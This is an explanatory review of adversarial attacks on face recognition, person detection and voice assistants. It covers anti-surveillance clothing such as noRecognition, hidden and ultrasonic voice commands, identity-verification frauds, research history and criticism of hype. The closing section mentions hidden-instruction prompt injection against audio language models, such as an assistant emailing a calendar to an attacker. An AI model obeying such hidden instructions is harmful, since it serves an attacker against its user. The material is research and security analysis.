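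The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for online privacy, tested several brands for its *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. According to the blog justNICE, every garment from two of the brands, Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing, avoided the "human detected" alert of an ordinary Imou security camera. This was a physical test on a real product, but it covered only one camera and the first of the three tasks. The blog also warns that a camera can still identify someone wearing Cap_able's clothes if only the face is in the frame.

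When Cap_able's clothes first attracted attention in 2023, the face recognition vendor NtechLab said that its software worked on the wearers anyway, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab has an obvious interest in saying so, but Cap_able's co-founder Rachele Didero also told The New York Sun that the garments could not stay effective forever. The security expert Bruce Schneier fears that such clothing is mostly "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. His *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) adds that even a well-tested pattern may stop working when the operator updates the software.

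The most thoroughly documented project of 2026 is noRecognition, by Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City. He presented it in August at Black Hat and Def Con, two large security conferences. Fast Company Middle East reports that he ran 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that confuse 11 models at once. The number of different patterns was probably smaller than the 31 million given in some reports, since the project tries each pattern on several models.

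hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post about the project's research page, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. One of the person detectors came from the firmware of a surveillance camera. Swearingen had taken apart the model file used on Flock cameras, which read number plates in thousands of American communities, according to rawveg (2026), in *The Camouflage Hoodie*. So this was close to a white-box attack on a commercial product. A company that ships its model inside a device gives it to anyone who can extract it, and the attacker then needs no surrogate.

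In simulation, full-body garments hid the wearer from the camera's detector in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). The tests used different people from those on whom the program had optimised the patterns. The figure was 90% for a publicly available version of YOLO v5.

A detector may also miss someone just because a garment hides their body shape. The project therefore repeats each test with a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts the result. If the black garment hid the wearer in 10% of tests and the patterned one did so in 65%, the pattern would account for 55 percentage points. This is a better control than the one in the 2016 glasses experiment. However, the 61.7% figure counts all missed detections without this subtraction, so the pattern's own contribution may be smaller.

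The clothes on sale are a T-shirt, a sweatshirt and a neck gaiter, none of which covers the whole body. Real fabric folds and stretches as the wearer walks, and at 50 metres an ordinary camera loses the fine detail of a pattern. In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) describes the results as promising but sees "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

In the first public test, Swearingen wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con. Bitdefender reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, although Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge. TechSpot quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective." The test is good evidence that an optimised pattern can work against a camera in use, but much weaker evidence that a shirt would, because a car's body is large and stiff and the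 wrap covered nearly all of it.

It also provides no evidence about face recognition. In an interview for the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, Swearingen discusses why that is a different problem. The camera still stores the picture, so the operator can search it later with other software or have somebody look at it. Clothing therefore has the same weakness as the cloaked photos discussed earlier, because it must fool future models as well as present ones.

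According to Fast Company Middle East, the project keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This may delay a response, but every camera that records the garment also collects a picture that could be used for training. The tests with rectangular patches showed that a model trained on one kind of pattern can withstand fairly different ones, so giving each buyer an individual pattern, as noRecognition does, should help only if the patterns differ in the features that the detector responds to.

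In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises created by designers under realistic conditions, with real people in front of a live face recognition system. They conclude that digital perturbations work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition. Results from the face paint tested on 20 volunteers are consistent with this, since the paint lowered accuracy far less on real faces than in simulation.

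### Voice assistants on sale

Researchers tested commercial voice assistants before they tested cars, though often with sounds other than slightly altered speech. In 2017, DolphinAttack used ultrasonic commands to start a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switch an Android phone to flight mode and change the settings of an Audi's navigation system. The loudspeaker had to be within two metres of the device. Siri also responded only to a wake phrase in the owner's voice, so the attackers needed recordings of the owner or had to try many synthetic voices until one worked.

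Devil's Whisper (2020) is closer to the attacks of Carlini and Wagner because it hid spoken commands in songs. Its recordings worked on Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana when played through a loudspeaker. That is a stronger result than any for the cars, where only one of the five functions ever failed. But the attackers had trained a surrogate model on the services' responses, which is difficult to do with a car.

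In *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella made an Echo play recorded commands through its own loudspeaker, and the device carried them out. They could order goods, change calendar entries and control household appliances this way. The commands were ordinary, intelligible speech, and the recogniser transcribed them correctly. The attack worked because the Echo did not check where a command came from.

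Amazon rated these flaws as medium severity and said it had fixed the one that let a malicious Alexa app keep running through long silences. Advertising prompted other changes. In April 2017 a Burger King commercial included a question to Google's assistant about the Whopper, and Google Home devices in viewers' homes answered it. Google blocked the commercial's audio within hours. Amazon stores acoustic fingerprints of its own commercials so that they do not wake Echo devices. For unknown recordings, its servers check whether many devices are picking up the same sound at once. This check works against a television broadcast but not against a recording aimed at one household.

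Assistants can also require a PIN before unlocking a door, or check who is speaking before reading out personal information. All these measures leave the speech recogniser unchanged but limit what an attacker can achieve by fooling it. They protect equally well against an intruder who shouts a command through the letterbox. However, a PIN does not help when the product is the transcript itself, as with software that transcribes meetings.

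### Who attacks in practice

Researchers have fooled cars, cameras and voice assistants on the market, at least occasionally. It is much less clear whether anyone else does. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) state their view in the title of their paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. In one case study, they examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and a commercial detector that judges pages by their appearance. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping the company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should take an attacker's costs into account, and that companies have reasonably given other threats priority.

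A page with a blurred logo still looks like the company's page to its victim, so it is also an adversarial example, made by hand. The case study therefore shows that criminals exploit the errors of learned models, which they find by trial and experience, as the spammers of 2004 did.

Among the three kinds of recogniser, the largest documented frauds have targeted face verification. MITRE, an American non-profit, describes one such fraud in ATLAS, its public database of attacks on AI systems. Two people in Shanghai bought portrait photos and personal data, and used software to turn the photos into videos of moving faces. They then modified phones to send a prepared video to a tax office's verification system in place of the camera's picture. Between 2018 and their arrest, they issued false invoices through a shell company and took about 77 million dollars.

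The second case concerns ID.me, a company that verifies identities for American authorities. A man in New Jersey obtained fake driving licences that combined other people's details with photos of himself in various wigs. He wore the matching wig for each selfie. From October 2020 to December 2021, he filed at least 180 false unemployment claims with the state of California and received at least 3.4 million dollars.

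In both cases the face recogniser probably matched the faces correctly, but the checks for a live person and a genuine document failed. The video showed the owner of the stolen photo, and the man in the wig was the man on the licence. An attacker who can replace the camera's picture with a file avoids the problems of printing and lighting, so adding an optimised perturbation would be comparatively easy, but it is unnecessary if the video of the victim is convincing.

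ATLAS includes an attack that used an optimised physical pattern against a commercial face identification service. MITRE's own testers carried it out as an exercise.

Crude methods are also common among people who want to evade recognition. Opponents of Flock cameras have been damaging them, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), and at least 100 cities have switched theirs off or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. The research institute RAND similarly found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply, because they require a great deal of knowledge and cheaper, more effective alternatives often exist. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further.

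The records may be incomplete, because a successful adversarial attack looks like an ordinary error. If a camera fails to match a face or an assistant mishears a sentence, nobody is likely to search the input for a perturbation, and most systems do not keep the input for long. Companies also have little reason to publicise such cases. A database built from court cases, news reports and researchers' own disclosures will therefore mostly contain attacks that somebody noticed.

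Attacks may go unrecorded, but this is much more likely for dodging than for impersonation. When a camera fails to recognise someone, there is no victim to complain. Impersonation for money usually leaves a victim who does, which gives investigators a reason to reconstruct the method. The known large frauds used videos and wigs, and this is fair evidence of how fraudsters work, although two cases are very few. The lack of recorded dodging cases is almost no evidence that dodging is rare.

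Attackers can also buy optimised patterns instead of computing gradients themselves. According to rawveg, 1,138 people had pledged 194,103 dollars for noRecognition's clothing by 4 September 2026, against a goal of 5,000 dollars. Few of them could have optimised such a pattern themselves. If the clothes work even moderately well, people will be wearing optimised patterns on ordinary streets, and the camera operators may not notice.

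## How researchers have studied the three attacks

Most of the methods behind adversarial glasses, stickers and recordings date from 2015 to 2019, when separate lines of research on faces, objects and voices became one field. The researchers cited one another almost from the start, but most of the methods they shared were developed for images and then applied to sound.

### How the three lines met

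Work on the voice attack came first. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and two colleagues (2015) made commands that phones recognised but people took for noise. All four then joined a Berkeley group that included Carlini and Wagner, and together they improved on the attack in *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016). They already knew that altered image files could fool a classifier, but they knew of nobody who had made a harmless-looking physical object that is misclassified when photographed.

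Two papers filled that gap before the end of the year, one with printed glasses and one with printed photos. Both cite the work on hidden voice commands. Kurakin and colleagues also suggested combining the ideas, for example in a song that contains a command or in faint markings on a face.

The voice and glasses teams faced the same problem, because neither a loudspeaker nor a printer reproduces a computed pattern exactly. A loudspeaker's membrane can't follow very sharp spikes, so Carlini and colleagues added a penalty for them, much as the glasses team penalised unprintable colours. Both teams also measured how their device distorted the pattern and tried to correct for it.

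For the voice commands this was not enough, so the researchers made the loudspeaker part of the optimisation. The program played a candidate sound, recorded it, compared the recording with the target and adjusted for the difference, repeating this 50 times for each short frame. One command took 32 hours to produce. CMU Sphinx, an older system that does not use a neural network, then recognised the command in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away. Work on physical robustness therefore began with sound as well as images. There is no sign that Sharif and colleagues borrowed from the voice work for their glasses, since they mention it only to say that their own work concerns cameras.

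From 2017, researchers explicitly borrowed from earlier attacks. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* took its printability term from the glasses attack on face recognition, but criticised the earlier tests for their steady pose, distance and lighting. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner applied much of the work on images to speech recognition. They took the optimisation problem from Szegedy's team, the idea for their second loss function from their own attack on image classifiers, and expectation over transformation from the turtle attack.

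Researchers attacking speech recognition needed a model of hearing, which they could not get from the image papers. Schönherr and colleagues took one from acoustics, using the hearing thresholds behind MP3 compression. Qin and colleagues then combined auditory masking with expectation over transformation. Qin's coauthors included Carlini and Goodfellow. Goodfellow had also worked on the first adversarial images and on the printed photos.

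The publication venues show the same convergence. The papers on hidden commands, the glasses and DolphinAttack appeared at security conferences. The turtle paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2018, and the paper by Qin's team appeared there in 2019. Qin's team gives a scientific reason for studying speech, namely to find out which properties of adversarial examples hold for neural networks in general and which hold only for images.

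### A field built mostly on images

Serban and colleagues limited their 2020 survey to object recognition, partly because most publications target it and partly because its examples are easier to illustrate. When they list other tasks, they cite five papers on malware detection, two on speech recognition and one on face recognition. Chen and colleagues likewise found far fewer studies of audio than of images, and attributed this mainly to the complexity of audio signals and speech recognisers.

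Reference lists and tables give a rough idea of the imbalance. Of the 41 references in Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper, six describe attacks on audio systems and one describes an attack on face recognition. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and vehicles, tabulates 29 adversarial attacks on machine vision. Thirteen target object detectors, four target object classifiers, and none targets a face recogniser, although the survey's example of the simplest kind of device is a door lock with face recognition. Both sources show an imbalance in the same direction, but a survey of robots will naturally favour objects and a reference list reflects the needs of one paper, so these counts cannot give a ratio for the whole literature.

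The imbalance affected how researchers measured changes to sound. Carlini and Wagner explain that most image researchers had settled on measures such as the largest change to any pixel, and say they "follow this convention" for audio. That same year, Schönherr and colleagues objected that this constraint was borrowed from images and ignored how people hear. MP3 compression already used a better measure.

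The convention also suited some attacks on images poorly. In their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues complain that most research requires only that an altered image resemble the original, whereas real applications often impose other conditions, such as that glasses made to fool face recognition look like ordinary glasses.

Research on images also shaped what researchers expected of speech. Carlini and Wagner ended their paper by asking, among other open questions, whether audio attacks would work over the air, whether one perturbation could work on any recording, and whether attacks would transfer to other models. Researchers had already answered yes to all three for images. The analogy held at least partly for the first two but was misleading on transfer.

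Qin's team aimed to "match the power of attacks on images", which they described as both imperceptible and effective in the physical world. Achieving both was harder than this comparison suggests, because the image attacks that still worked when the camera moved were usually easy to see.

### Test subjects, success and publication

Among the papers on early physical attacks, only "Hidden Voice Commands" properly tested what people perceive. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that they would need a study with human participants to measure how conspicuous the glasses are, and left it for later. Carlini and Wagner invited readers to listen to the recordings themselves.

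Carlini and colleagues played normal and distorted commands to two phones, with background noise, and asked people online to write down what they heard:

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK Google | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Turn on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call 911 | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The researchers expected the distorted "call 911" to be unintelligible, but people understood it better than the normal version. The commands made with full knowledge of the CMU Sphinx speech recognizer were much harder for people to understand, and only one of 377 transcriptions captured the meaning.

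Listeners who know the words of a command understand the audio immediately, so Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues withhold the text of some commands on the website for their paper, *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019).

In the face recognition studies, the authors were often the test subjects. This was practical because the wearer has to be someone the model has been trained to recognize and has to return for several sessions. The 2016 paper's fourth author did not take part because he was too far away. The drawback is that the wearers knew what the experiment was meant to show, although they had little influence on the outcome beyond how they held their heads.

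Success also means different things in the three lines of research. In face recognition, causing any wrong answer is a serious goal, known as dodging, because it lets someone go unrecognised. For speech, Carlini and Wagner call attacks that cause just any error usually uninteresting, since turning "sentence" into "sentense" hardly helps an attacker. Their own attack had to produce an exact sentence, so a 100% success rate for it is a very different achievement from a 100% success rate for dodging.

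Researchers in each line of work vary in whether they release their code and data. Carlini and Wagner released theirs, which made it easier for others to build on the attack and to dispute claims about it. The code for the three road-sign attacks later tested on commercial cars, however, was not public.

Some of the disputes are between people who had built competing attacks. At least three of the people who wrote the 2021 survey defending the transfer of speech attacks had also worked on *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a song attack whose transfer was one of the points in dispute. Hadi Abdullah, lead author of the survey that found almost no transfer, had earlier built signal-processing attacks that do not depend on transfer. This does not make either side wrong, but a replication by an outside group would carry more weight.

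Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw before publishing it. The 2016 glasses paper includes a successful attack on Face++ but does not mention contacting the company. Schönherr and colleagues took apart some of the Amazon Echo's firmware and found signs that it used Kaldi, but they attacked only Kaldi itself. In 2026, the AudioHijack team reported its results to the companies concerned. Disclosure may be less useful here than for ordinary software flaws, because a company cannot fix a weakness in a trained model by correcting a line of code.

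When papers include an ethics statement, it mostly concerns the participants. Carlini and colleagues consulted their university's review board, which exempted the listening study. The researchers paid participants $1.80 per task plus 20 cents for each correct transcription, and argued that harmless phrases posed very little risk. The glasses paper has no ethics statement. Neither paper settles whether publishing a working attack helps defenders more than attackers.

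### Privacy for faces, crime for voices

The 2016 papers also differ in who would use the attack. Sharif and colleagues mention criminals, but also a shopper who wants to avoid aggressive face recognition by merchants. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a phone reveal its owner's location, switch to flight mode or open a malicious web page.

Popular accounts made the contrast sharper. The Daily Swig's *Adversarial attacks against machine learning systems*, for example, links attacks on face recognition to demonstrators who use stickers and make-up against surveillance cameras, and attacks on speech recognition to a "malicious actor" who hides a command in a song.

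Part of this difference is justified, because someone who dodges a camera interferes with a record of their own movements, whereas a hidden command takes over somebody else's device. But these are different goals, and people can pursue either one against face or speech recognition. Impersonating someone to unlock their phone is much like giving their assistant a hidden command. Stopping a recogniser from transcribing one's own speech is the counterpart of dodging a camera.

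Attacks on speech recognition could plausibly protect privacy too. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* describes a hypothetical device whose soft background noise would make mass surveillance systems transcribe conversations as silence. Such systems depend on transcription because nobody can search huge archives of recordings without converting them to text. This use has received less attention than face dodging, and the technology is less mature, since the device would have to work over the air and on live speech.

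Face dodging can be harmful. The same glasses that could help a protester avoid being matched in a police database could also help a banned gambler enter a casino.

### What popular accounts added

The researchers tested the stop sign stickers by running cropped photos and video frames through two sign classifiers that they had trained themselves. They did not test the stickers on a self-driving car, though the best-known claim is that the stickers fooled one. The Daily Swig wrote that they could "fool the computer vision system of a self-driving car".

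The same claim appears in academic writing. Li and colleagues cite the sticker study when they write that small perturbations may make an autonomous vehicle misinterpret a stop sign. The mistake is easy to make because the original paper describes its drive-by test as simulating an autonomous vehicle and warns of severe consequences for such vehicles.

Boing Boing wrote that the researchers could use the glasses to fool "industrial-strength facial recognition systems", including Alibaba's payment system. But the researchers had worn the glasses only in front of two models they had trained, and had tested the commercial service Face++ only with edited image files. Boing Boing also listed Colin Powell among the people the wearers had impersonated, although that attempt mostly failed.

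The study of hidden voice commands tested them on two phones and CMU Sphinx. The commands reached the phones at about 88 decibels, so anyone nearby would have heard them, though not necessarily understood them. Android Police (2018) nevertheless described them as "unheard commands" to devices such as Google Home and Amazon Echo. Nextgov's earlier article, *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017), more accurately compared them to the speech of a "fearsome demon".

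The first two accounts describe an attack on a research model as an attack on a finished product, and the third describes unintelligible sound as silence. All three make the attack seem closer to practical use than it was. Later attacks, such as Devil's Whisper, came closer to doing some of what these accounts claimed.

### Classifications and the field's criticism of itself

In its 2025 catalogue, NIST classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The glasses, the stickers and the altered recordings count as evasion because they change the input to a trained model to cause a wrong output. NIST classifies attacks on generative AI separately, with prompt injection as one category. AudioHijack, which makes an audio language model follow a hidden instruction, would fit there, even though it computes its perturbation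 much as the older attacks on speech recognition do.

Li and colleagues classify attacks as visual or audio, which puts the stickers in one group and attacks on speech recognition in another. Chen and colleagues divide a speech system into its parts, such as the microphone, the feature formula and the neural network, and classify attacks by the part they exploit. Their scheme is the most useful for deciding where to apply a remedy.

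The move to language models has also led some leading researchers to question the field's progress. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that even the "toy" problem of small perturbations remains unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that the problems now studied in language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and warn that another decade may bring no meaningful progress.

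Attacks on multimodal models are harder to evaluate than those in the older benchmarks, where a program can check that no pixel changed by more than 8 levels and that the label is wrong. When a model describes a picture in words, the success rate depends heavily on how closely researchers require the description to match the attacker's target.

But the contrast with the past is weaker for physical attacks. Attacks using glasses and stickers never had a clear limit on the size of the change, and results for road signs already depended on whether researchers counted frames or whole drives. Some attacks on language models are also easy to judge. If a hidden instruction tells an assistant to email someone's calendar to the attacker, researchers can check whether the email was sent.
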